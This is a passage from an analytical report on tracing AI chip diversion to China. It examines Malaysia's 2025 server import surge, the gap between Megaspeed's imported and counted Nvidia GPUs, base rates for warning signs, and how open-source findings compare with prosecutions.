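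The Center for a New American Security, another think tank that the newspaper named, argued in *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) that the closures make both countries less safe by raising the risk of miscalculation. That argument doesn't settle how much researchers should reveal.

Keeping a method secret has a drawback too, because outsiders can't check it for errors. Grunewald and Fist explained how they estimated dealers' stock from online listings, so readers could see that duplicates might have inflated the total. A reasonable compromise is to save the full set of records first, then publish the counting rules and results but withhold the addresses of web pages that officials could easily take down. Another research group can check the original records in private.

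## Testing innocent explanations

A jump in imports or an odd-looking buyer can have several causes, and diversion is only one of them. To choose between the explanations, an analyst needs a second record that doesn't come from the same data as the first, and in which the explanations predict different things. The procedure is short:

1. List every explanation that could have produced the anomaly, including the dull ones.
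2. Write down what each one predicts in a second record, with a size and a date if possible.
3. Look in that record.
4. State how much remains unexplained, without calling the remainder diversion.

Electricity use is a better test than more months of import data, which help little if every explanation predicts high imports. Servers add to a country's electricity use only if they are running there. Writing the prediction down before looking at the data helps, because an analyst can make almost any result fit smuggling afterwards.

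| Lawful cause | Real instance | What it predicts in a second record |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre boom | Johor's growth since 2021 | Electricity use rises within months of the imports |
| Buying ahead of a rule | Suspected in Malaysia before May 2025 | Imports drop below normal after the deadline |
| Rental to Chinese customers | Chinese engineers reportedly building models in Malaysia in 2025 | The servers stay and draw power, and leases name Chinese tenants |
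| Assembly for re-export | Supermicro's and Wiwynn's work in Malaysia | Parts come in and declared servers go out |
| Repairs and returns | No well-documented case for AI servers | The same serial numbers cross the border twice |
| Licensed sales | About $60 million of H20s from August 2025 | The seller's accounts or filings mention them |
| Changed customs code | Drones, which got their own heading in 2022 | Another code falls by about the same amount |

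Some of these causes won't apply to a given anomaly. Licensed sales to China could explain H20s in Shenzhen, for example, but not servers arriving in Malaysia. Several causes can also operate at once. The Coalition for a Prosperous America notes that Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam have attracted real factory investment while some Chinese goods pass through them to avoid US tariffs. Finding a real boom therefore doesn't rule out diversion.

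### Malaysia's import surge of 2025

Taiwan's reported computer exports to Malaysia reached $2.74 billion in April 2025, almost seven times the monthly average for 2024. A change in customs codes probably doesn't explain the increase. If exporters had only reclassified servers from one code to another under the same heading, a narrow series would have risen while a broader one stayed flat. Tom's Hardware published two series, one of which seems broader than the other, and both rose by about $1.9 billion between March 2023 and March 2025.

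Assembly from Taiwanese parts doesn't explain much either. According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan's exports of computer parts to Malaysia were $60.8 million in March 2025, up from $15 million a year earlier. Its exports of complete systems were about 30 times as large. However, a factory could import nearly finished machines and only fit them into racks. In that case, Malaysia's server exports should have risen by a similar amount a month or two later, so they would be the next record to check.

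Plenty of evidence shows that Malaysia was building data centres on a large scale. ISEAS puts investment at more than $34 billion and names Google, AWS, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent among the investors. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) gives nearly $100 billion since 2021, so the two totals probably count different things. The government had approved 117 data-centre projects by November 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Approvals are weaker evidence than open sites, and the main utility was supplying only 36 data centres early that year.

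The best evidence is data centres' electricity use, which more than doubled between March 2025 and March 2026. By the end of July 2025, it had not yet grown enough to run everything imported from January to April, assuming those imports were all AI servers. The shortfall corresponds to roughly $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion of servers, which buyers may not have installed yet.

**Chinese customers.** Many of the servers could have served Chinese companies without leaving Malaysia. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre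 capacity serves the Chinese market. That half, about 700 megawatts, is at least two and a half times what the servers from early 2025 needed. The estimate dates from late 2026 and includes ordinary servers, so it shows only that Chinese demand for computing in Malaysia was large.

A Chinese company's use of AI chips in Malaysia was generally lawful in 2025 if the company rented them, but not if its Malaysian subsidiary had bought them from an exporter without a licence. Electricity figures can't distinguish renting from buying, because the servers draw the same power either way. The analyst would need the invoice or the lease, but Malaysia doesn't require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia may have better records than the government, since it asks its cloud partners for some customer information and limits their Chinese business to 49% of their services.

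**Buying ahead of the diffusion rule.** A rush to buy before the rule's compliance deadline could explain the steep climb in Malaysian imports in March and April 2025, but not the earlier rise, which began in December 2023, more than a year before the rule was published. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme that the US government later abandoned, appeared on 15 January 2025. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

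If buyers brought purchases forward, imports should have dropped afterwards. Imports from January to April exceeded the 2024 rate by about $4.8 billion, a year's worth of imports at that rate, so the drop should have been long and obvious unless demand was also growing quickly. The published series ends in April, before any drop could appear.

Steady imports after May wouldn't prove that nobody had been buying early. The United States announced on 13 May that it was dropping the rule, but Baker Botts' *Post-Recission Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy* describes reports that officials were soon drafting new limits on chip exports to the region. Buyers who heard about them had a new reason to hurry.

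**Onward diversion.** If servers were diverted, some should have left Malaysia under false descriptions, and at least one shipment apparently did. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers were going from one Asian country to another, falsely declared as electric components. At $300,000 to $400,000 each, the shipment would have contained 30 to 40 servers. This is direct evidence of the method, but the shipment was worth less than half a per cent of the imports in April 2025 alone, and the authorities announced it 18 months later.

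The largest estimate comes from the $3.2 billion gap that Epoch AI found between China's recorded server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded exports to China in 2024 and 2025. Taiwan's reported exports to Malaysia were about $11.3 billion in the first 16 months of that period. Even if the whole gap was smuggled AI servers, it would equal about 28% of that 16-month total, and a smaller share of the full two years' exports. The comparison is rough because China should record a Taiwanese-built server as an import from Taiwan, and because neither China's nor Malaysia's figures include servers that smugglers hid from both customs services.

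The build-out, including lawful rental to Chinese companies, therefore seems to explain most of the surge. Early buying probably explains some of its timing. Diversion through Malaysia happened, but the records don't show whether it accounted for 1% of the 2025 imports or 25%.

### What officials, Nvidia and analysts concluded

Malaysian officials have not published a finding either way. Police opened an investigation in April 2025 under the Strategic Trade Act, Malaysia's export control law, with help from customs, the tax authority and the central bank. Nineteen months later, the home minister called the investigation "certainly very complex", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). In June 2025, the trade ministry pointed out that AI servers were not controlled goods under Malaysian law. In July 2025, the government began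 requiring permits to send US AI chips out of the country.

In November 2026 the government's statements were harder to reconcile. Trade minister Johari Ghani said on 10 November that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" or formal foreign request. On 13 November the ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking whether any chips had been re-exported, while Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) then reported a review of whether re-exports had complied with Malaysian law, in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.

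Johari told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026). He asked the United States for a list of buyers so that Malaysia could monitor whether the chips were sent elsewhere. This makes the earlier reassurances much weaker, because a government that doesn't know who imported the chips would probably have seen no sign of diversion whether or not it was taking place.

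Nvidia doesn't appear to have published an explanation of the surge. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia has intensified its checks on buyers in Malaysia. This suggests that the company took the risk seriously but doesn't show what it found.

Independent analysts were mostly cautious. Lennart Heim offered early buying or local processing as explanations. Tom's Hardware expected at least some of the high-end machines to end up in Malaysian data centres. *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny* (Ali, 2025) noted that no public data showed where the GPUs finally went. BIS went further in November 2026, when it listed Malaysia among five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but its rule does not estimate how many of the 2025 imports were diverted.

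### How often a warning sign is wrong

The same caution applies to individual buyers. Even when a warning sign is common among diverters, most companies that show it can still be honest, because there are so many more honest companies. As an illustration, since nobody knows the real numbers, suppose that 2% of companies buying AI servers divert them, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of diverters and 10% of honest buyers. Only about 14% of the companies showing the sign would be diverters. If a second sign has the same frequencies and is independent of the first within each group, about 57% of the companies showing both would be diverters.

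| Among 1,000 buyers | Diverters | Honest buyers | Chance that a buyer in this row is a diverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| First sign present | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Both signs present | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57% |

The 14% comes from

16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 14%.

The first sign makes diversion seven times likelier than before, yet six out of seven flagged buyers are honest. The second sign keeps 80% of the remaining diverters and only 10% of the remaining honest buyers, which raises the figure to

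12.8 / (12.8 + 9.8) ≈ 57%.

The base rate, or the share of all buyers who divert chips, matters as much as the signs. If 0.2% of buyers divert, a buyer showing one sign has a 1.6% chance of being a diverter, and a buyer showing two has an 11% chance. If 10% divert, those chances rise to 47% and 88%. Random inspections would be the best way to estimate the base rate. Court cases are a poor substitute because prosecutors choose buyers who already look suspicious. The share of buyers who divert also differs from the share of chips diverted, since one large diverter can move more chips than a hundred small ones.

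### Two articles, one dataset

The 57% figure holds only if the second sign is independent of the first. Suppose the first sign is an article about a suspicious customs record, and another outlet then writes about the same record. The second article is just as likely to appear if the buyer is honest, so all 16 diverters and all 98 honest buyers have two articles about them. The chance of diversion is still 14%. An analyst who counted the articles as separate signs would reach 57%, or 91% after a third article, without any new evidence about the buyer.

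The reports on Malaysia's April 2025 imports all went back to one X user. Heim's earlier post credited the same user, and all of these sources relied on Taiwan's export statistics. Downloading the figures again could catch a copying error, but it couldn't show where the servers went.

Citing government attention as evidence can be circular in the same way. Baker Botts attributes US scrutiny of Malaysia and Thailand partly to the surges in chip shipments. If officials drafted restrictions because of the import figures, an analyst can't cite the restrictions as separate evidence that the imports were suspicious.

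Some signs, such as a company's newness and its low capital, overlap only partly. Suppose that among buyers already flagged as new, 90% of diverters and 60% of honest companies have low capital. Low capital is then only 1.5 times as common among diverters, so finding it raises the chance of diversion from 14% to about 20%.

### The cost of being wrong

In the illustrative example, publicly naming all 114 buyers with the first sign would cast suspicion on 98 honest companies. Waiting for the second sign would reduce the number of honest companies named to about 10, but would miss 7 of the 20 diverters. One sign therefore justifies asking a company for its delivery records, but not naming it publicly.

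Suspicion can also cost a company's business partners money. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre. YTL is a Malaysian conglomerate and an Nvidia cloud partner. YTL Power, which owns the group's data-centre business, lost RM5.5 billion (about $1.3 billion), or an eighth of its market value, in the week of 10 November 2026. Teoh attributes the fall to investors trying to gauge the company's exposure to Megaspeed, but the expected US restrictions may also have contributed.

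Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. One said that once the United States opens an investigation into a company, "no lender will touch you". An honest company could run out of money before investigators cleared it.

Restrictions on chip exports harm transit countries even when most of their buyers are honest. A Malaysian bank with no Chinese connections now needs its supplier to get a US licence for servers it could have bought without one a month earlier. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the new restrictions may endanger Malaysian data-centre projects that depend on Chinese demand, including any that had been renting out chips lawfully. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion.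 If officials treat rising imports as evidence of tolerance, a country could face these penalties for building data centres.

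## Megaspeed: combining import records, ownership and site counts

Megaspeed International rents out Nvidia hardware from data centres in South-East Asia, mainly in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that the company became the region's largest buyer of that hardware in less than three years. Few cases offer as much public evidence to compare, because journalists and researchers have studied Megaspeed's imports and owners, and Nvidia has counted equipment at its sites. The import records cover about 50,000 more GPUs than Nvidia counted, and nobody has shown publicly where those GPUs are.

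### What Megaspeed imported

Megaspeed became widely known in October 2025 through a New York Times investigation, which found that it had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors, according to Tom's Hardware. Senator Cotton's office (2025) summarised the same investigation in a letter and put the purchases at nearly 2% of Nvidia's data-centre sales for the year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $115 billion in fiscal 2025, and 2% of that is $2.3 billion, so the two figures agree.

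Bloomberg published a larger total that December, using Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the data firm Big Trade Data. According to a summary of its investigation, *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware between 2023 and November 2025, containing 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them Blackwells.

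C4ADS gives the same $4.6 billion but dates it from 2022 to 2025. The two sources probably differ on when the company started. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) traces the legal entity to 2015, when it was called 7Road International, so it could have imported goods in 2022. The cloud business dates from 2023, and Bloomberg counted from then. Since the totals match, any imports in 2022 were too small to change the total, and 2023 is the safer starting date.

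The average price is

$4.6 billion / 136,000 ≈ $34,000 per GPU.

An average of about $34,000 per GPU is reasonable for H100s, since the servers that the Indian company Shreya sent to Russia averaged $32,500 per chip. It seems low for a mostly Blackwell purchase. A B300 server cost about $550,000 in the United States in 2026, or $69,000 per chip. If half the GPUs were H100s at Shreya's price and half were Blackwells at the B300 price, the average would be about $51,000, and $4.6 billion would have bought only 91,000 GPUs. The B300 is a later model than most of what Megaspeed bought, and large buyers get discounts, so the count could still be right. Some customs records may also have lacked a value, which would lower the average. Before reusing the 136,000 figure, it is worth checking whether Bloomberg took it from product descriptions or calculated it from prices.

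The choice of countries can also distort the total. If Megaspeed moved a server from Malaysia to Indonesia, the server could appear in both countries' import records. Anything it sent directly to Thailand, where it has a subsidiary, would be missing from the total.

Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. If "most" means more than half by value, it bought at least $2.3 billion of hardware in those weeks. Taiwan reported $2.74 billion of computer exports to Malaysia in April, so a single buyer may have caused much of the surge that drew attention to the country. The comparison is rough because some of the hardware went to Indonesia and some came through Aivres, the Californian arm of China's Inspur.

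### Who owned the company

Megaspeed began as part of the Chinese gaming company 7Road Holdings and separated from it five months after the first US chip controls, which would be about March 2023. Thairath Online, citing Bloomberg, reports that 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. Huang, who also uses the name Alice Huang, is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Ownership later passed to a Singapore shell company.

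A quick registry check could have made Megaspeed look safer than it was, because it was incorporated in 2015 and would not have looked new when it started buying chips eight years later. The useful entries were its former name and the change of shareholder, which led back to 7Road. Nvidia reportedly approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, which must refer to the 2023 business.

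Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online. The New York Times reported purchases of $2 billion, about 350 times as much. A lender or a customer paying in advance could lawfully have covered the difference, and Alibaba was a very large customer. But whoever financed the orders had a lot of influence over Megaspeed, even if they were not listed as a shareholder.

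For *The Megaspeed Mystery*, reporters Cheong and Lim (2025) visited the address of a company belonging to Megaspeed's Singaporean owner and found a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of the company as a member. Senator Cotton's letter describes near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, where the few employees said that they rarely saw the executives and that most of the executives were based in China. The executives' location is more interesting than the near-empty offices, because a cloud company keeps its equipment elsewhere and doesn't need many office staff.

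In November 2026, *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to connect the company with past Chinese state investment. Tom's Hardware had already reported that 7Road, Megaspeed's former parent, had state investors. Investment in a former parent is weak evidence of who controls Megaspeed now, so C4ADS is right to say only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS and Nvidia could both be right, because a Singaporean on the share register may be a nominee.

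Finding all 136,000 GPUs in Malaysia would clear Megaspeed of moving them to China, but the sales could still have been unlawful, depending on who owns the company. If its ultimate parent was in China, exporters needed a licence to supply it with advanced chips from November 2023 onwards. US investigators were looking at this possibility as well as at shipments to China, according to the summary of Bloomberg's report.

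### What Nvidia counted

Nvidia visited Megaspeed's data centres and gave US officials details of what it found. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg's description: "Megaspeed-owned servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs". Subtracting this from the imports gives

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs,

or about 37% of the total. At the average price they would be worth $1.7 billion.

The gap is less certain than the subtraction suggests. Bloomberg also reported that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. If more than half of the 136,000 imported GPUs were Blackwells, fewer than 68,000 were older models. Even if all of those were there, together with 5,000 Blackwells, the total would be at most 73,000, which is 13,000 short of Nvidia's figure. At least three readings would remove the contradiction:

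| Reading | GPUs not counted |
|---|---|
| The 86,000 includes Blackwells in warehouses as well as those in data centres | 50,000 |
| "Equivalent" means H100-equivalents, with each Blackwell counted as 2.5 | About 61,000 |
| The customs records left out 13,000 older GPUs | About 63,000 |

On the second reading, 68,000 older GPUs and 7,200 Blackwells would be 75,200 chips, or 86,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate of 50,000 is the lowest of the three.

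Nvidia, however, said in mid-November 2025 that its visits had confirmed that the GPUs its partners shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be". A month later it said that it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. As the seller, Nvidia had an interest in finding the chips, and it did not give a percentage or a count. If it meant 95% of the GPUs, fewer than 7,000 would remain to be found.

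### What could fill the gap

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | US officials saw chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre | No published total for the warehouses |
| Transit | A batch of Blackwells arrived in November 2025 | Most had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report |
| Other sites | Nvidia and Megaspeed described different sets of sites | Tens of thousands of GPUs need a lot of power |
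| Resale in the region | Nvidia counted only equipment that Megaspeed owned | No published record of a sale |
| Diversion to China | Blackwell equipment at a Shanghai site with reported links to the founder | Covers a tiny fraction of the gap |
| Double counting | Two countries' import records in one total | No estimate of the overlap |

Storage is the simplest explanation for at least part of the gap. A company that bought more than half of its hardware in six weeks would probably have had nowhere to plug much of it in. Nvidia said it had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the equipment there hadn't gone to China, but it declined to say whether the quantity stored there matched the gap. The boxes that US officials found also support this explanation, though the published accounts don't give their number. But storage becomes less convincing with time, because few lawful owners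 would leave $1.7 billion of chips in boxes for a year while customers were competing to rent them.

Transit can account for the batch that arrived in November 2025, if it came after Nvidia's visits, but not for Blackwells that had reached Malaysia or Indonesia by May.

A data centre that Nvidia missed would have to be large, because 50,000 Blackwells need about 115 megawatts (MW) by the power figures from the balance test, although Megaspeed could have divided them among several rented halls. *MegaSpeed*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a "massive buildout" by the company across Malaysia, with Alibaba as its primary customer. The reviewers had long been tracking the buildout but could not get access to any Megaspeed cloud service to test it, which could mean that Alibaba had rented everything or that some of the advertised capacity didn't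 exist.

Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centres ended Megaspeed's contract at a Malaysian site and gave Megaspeed's 68.4 MW to another company, Zenplayer. That much power could run roughly 42,000 H100s or 30,000 Blackwells, a large share of the chips Nvidia counted. Megaspeed's servers there must have moved elsewhere or passed to Zenplayer, so a new count of the site wouldn't match Nvidia's old one.

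Resale could explain missing equipment because Nvidia counted only what Megaspeed owned. If Megaspeed had imported 10,000 GPUs and sold them to a customer in the same building, Nvidia would not have counted them, even though they were still there. Whether such a sale was lawful would depend on who owned the buyer.

There is real evidence of chips in China, but it covers only a small number. The GB300 rack in the Shanghai filings holds 72 chips, about 0.14% of a 50,000-GPU gap. Suppliers began delivering GB300 racks in July 2025, so this one can't have been part of the buying rush before 15 May. It could have arrived with the November batch, or it may be unrelated to Megaspeed's imports.

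Bloomberg also found a Chinese-language presentation that Megaspeed circulated to investors in 2024, which described a very large cluster built "in a specific area" without naming the area. It also found that a Chinese company using the same branding as Megaspeed later advertised jobs near the Shanghai site working on restricted Nvidia GPUs. The adverts are a better lead on the missing Blackwells than the presentation, which is poor evidence because Nvidia had barely begun to ship Blackwells in 2024.

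These explanations could all be true at once. For example, 25,000 GPUs could have been in warehouses, 10,000 at sites that Nvidia hadn't visited, 5,000 counted twice in the records and 10,000 in China. The published totals would be the same as if all 50,000 had been in warehouses.

### How Epoch AI treated the uncertainty

In the list of allegations for its April 2026 estimate of smuggled chips, Epoch AI records the whole Megaspeed gap as 50,000 diverted chips. It assumes that 80% were B200s, which makes the total equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. If Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells, the share of Blackwells among the missing chips could be higher than 80%.

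The simulation behind the estimate is more cautious than the list and allows the number of diverted Megaspeed chips to be as low as zero, because the evidence is investigative reporting. The range for the Supermicro case, which is based on an indictment, starts at half the alleged amount. Epoch AI also treats Megaspeed as separate from the unnamed buyer in that indictment, since reports name Aivres and Nvidia as Megaspeed's suppliers. If the two were the same company, the list would count some chips twice.

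Quoting only the total hides this difference. The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed accounts for 39% of that. Without Megaspeed, the total is about 171,000.

The effect on the final estimate could be even larger, because Epoch AI assumes that publicly known cases cover about a quarter of all diversion and scales them up roughly fourfold. If half of Megaspeed's supposed 111,000 H100-equivalents went to China, they would add about 220,000 to the estimate before a discount for inaccurate reports, and if none did, they would add nothing. It is therefore right to start the range at zero, but much of the estimate still depends on an unresolved case.

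### The US investigation and the Entity List

US officials began investigating Megaspeed before newspapers did. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), dated 16 November and issued on 17 November, the investigation began in 2024, after Commerce's own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an on-site check with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

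The official suspicion is more useful as evidence because it came before the press reports. But the statement doesn't include what the monitoring found or what the agents saw in June. In it, officials promise to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether any did.

Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed five months before it gave assurances in November 2025 that the chips were where they should be. The statement gives no reason for the ban, and a company may well stop selling to a customer under investigation without concluding that it did anything wrong. But the ban makes it unclear how Megaspeed got the Blackwells that arrived that November. They may have been a late delivery of an earlier order, or an intermediary may have supplied them.

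On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, and notes that the rule does not say that any diversion took place. Officials can list a company on this basis without proving anything in court. BIS will review licence applications to supply the seven companies under a presumption of denial.

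The list contains some leads. It gives 7Road International as another name for the Singapore and Thai companies. It places PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, so an investigator should search both countries' registries. It also includes Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Reuters identified as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal avenue to protect its rights.

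No criminal charges against Megaspeed appear to have been made public by 5 December 2026. Bot Mutiny found none in late November, and on 3 December *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) still described a criminal investigation.

### Megaspeed and the two Asian inquiries

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In 2025 it said it operated from Singapore and followed all applicable rules, including US export controls. After the new reports in November 2026, it said it had conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It also hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and said Alice Huang had left in August 2025.

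*Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware, 13 November) reports that Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for all of its restricted GPUs. No result appears to have been published yet. Megaspeed would choose what to release, and a total alone would add little to Nvidia's count. A list of each machine and its location would let others check the audit. The article also reports that Singapore charged a Chinese national in a case involving 917 servers, but that charge is not against Megaspeed.

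Singapore's inquiry was still open on 24 November, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Police had confirmed in 2025 that they were checking for breaches of local law, but did not say which laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore did not want companies to use it as a "conduit" for getting around American controls. Singapore can examine the company's bank accounts and ownership, but the import records place the hardware in Malaysia and Indonesia.

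Malaysia is also investigating whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there re-exported chips, but it has required permits to export US AI chips only since July 2025, two months after Megaspeed's buying rush. Any chips that left before then would have produced at most an ordinary customs declaration, with whatever description the sender chose.

### Jensen Huang's two statements

Nvidia's chief executive gave Congress two written statements about Megaspeed in December 2026. For his closed interview with two House committees on 1 December, he wrote, "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." For the Senate Banking Committee two days later, he wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China."

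Hanson points out that the first sentence is about what Megaspeed did, while the second is only about what Huang believed. Proof of diversion would therefore contradict only the first. The Senate version also mentions recent reports of "possible diversion" and says that Nvidia has teams looking into them. It drops an earlier assurance that Nvidia had complied with all export control laws, and adds that no company can stop smuggling alone.

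The new wording means that Nvidia's chief executive no longer clearly backs the company's 2025 statement that the chips were in the right place. It is not an admission, because lawyers might have advised the change after 12 hours of questioning even if Nvidia had learned nothing new.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had agreed under oath that "some NVIDIA chips had been diverted to China". The quoted words don't mention Megaspeed, and other smuggling cases alone would make them true. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said the accounts of Huang and Nvidia's general counsel did not match, but public reports don't show where they differed.

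At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those documents, especially the notes from Nvidia's site visits, could be much more useful than the testimony for tracing the chips.

### The record that would settle it

Comparing the imports with Nvidia's count did the most to advance the investigation, because the gap between them gave investigators a specific quantity of goods to ask about. The customs records alone showed a very large buyer in a country full of new data centres, and the ownership records raised doubts about who was behind it. The comparison is also hard to dismiss as hostile, since the lower figure came from Nvidia, which sold the chips.

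The most useful missing record is an inventory by serial number. Nvidia and its partners should know the serial numbers of the hardware they supplied to Megaspeed. An inspector could check that list against every machine in every data centre and warehouse, ideally within a few days so that nobody could move servers from one site to the next. This would identify which machines are missing, rather than only estimate how many. If one of them turned up in Shanghai, its serial number would link it to Megaspeed's purchases.

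Reading the labels wouldn't be enough, because smugglers can copy them. The inspector would need to switch machines on and read the numbers from the chips. For boxed servers, a random sample would do. If 10% of the boxes held dummies, opening 50 at random would find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%.

A complete match would practically rule out the theory that Megaspeed sent tens of thousands of chips to China. It wouldn't show who owns the company, so it would still be unclear whether the sales needed a licence.

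## Comparing open-source findings with court cases and inspections

Court cases can test open-source findings because prosecutors can obtain messages, invoices and bank records that outsiders rarely see. In the latest example, the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), published on 8 December, announces charges that three men conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed isn't a defendant, and the allegation is unproven in court, but the allegation is consistent with the gap that Bloomberg found in import records a year earlier.

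### What was public before the charges

The table compares the best-known exposés since 2023 with the main official cases. "None known" means nobody seems to have publicly named the company before the authorities did.

| Matter | Public before official action | What started the inquiry | Outcome by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealers in Shenzhen | Reuters, June 2023 | No inquiry announced | No known charges |
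| Shreya's servers for Russia | Bloomberg, October 2024 | Unclear | US sanctions, October 2024 |
| TSMC dies in a Huawei chip | Commercial teardown, October 2024 | TSMC's report to the Commerce Department | Stricter rule for chip makers, November 2026 |
| ALX Solutions | None known | Unclear | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Hao Global | None known | Unclear | Guilty plea, 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | None known | Unclear | Four people charged, November 2025 |
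| Super Micro's intermediary | Financial Times on Super Micro servers at Chinese dealers, July 2025 | Unclear | Three people charged, March 2026; one guilty plea; a fourth person charged in December |
| Megaspeed | The New York Times, October 2025 | Commerce Department's own monitoring, 2024 | Entity List, November 2026 |
| DeepSeek's Blackwells | The Information, December 2025 | Unclear | No known charges |
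| Keelung case, Taiwan | None known | Unclear | Nine people charged, August 2026 |
| Earthmade | None known | Unclear | One person charged, September 2026 |
| 917 servers, Singapore | Earlier Singapore cases over other servers | Unclear | One person charged, November 2026 |

Open-source work worked best when it started from a particular product or a very large buyer. Officials later acted on Shreya, Megaspeed and the Huawei chip, although sanctions and an Entity List entry are not court findings.

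It was mostly blind to the companies in the criminal cases. In five of them (ALX, Hao Global, Janford, Keelung and Earthmade), no earlier report seems to have named the company. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate. If reporters really identified 45% of such companies in advance, they would still miss five in a row with a probability of

0.55^5 ≈ 5%.

The record therefore makes a high success rate unlikely but is compatible with a moderate one.

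An exposé published before charges are filed may still come after investigators have started work. The US inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024, more than a year before the first major article. The US sanctions came in the same month as Bloomberg's report on Shreya, so officials were probably already preparing them when the report appeared. An exposé can also be accurate without leading to charges, since a dealer in Shenzhen may be beyond the reach of US prosecutors.

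Some errors appear only when others repeat a finding. CSET's study of Chinese military purchases in 2020 concluded that probably none of the chips had needed an export licence. CSIS's report *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, written two years later, cites the study but describes the chips as "successfully purchased in defiance of U.S. restrictions".

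Official cases need the same care. On 1 December, EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five US cases. It mentioned guilty pleas, judgments and a decision to exclude key evidence, but described no conviction after a trial. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, gives a total that appears to combine four amounts:

510 + 300 + 160 + 3.89 ≈ $974 million.

These match the servers expressly alleged to have reached China in the Super Micro case, the servers in the Earthmade case, the GPUs in the Houston case and the wire transfers to Janford. If the total is made up of these items, it adds the wire transfers to the value of goods, and most of it rests on allegations.

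### The Super Micro case

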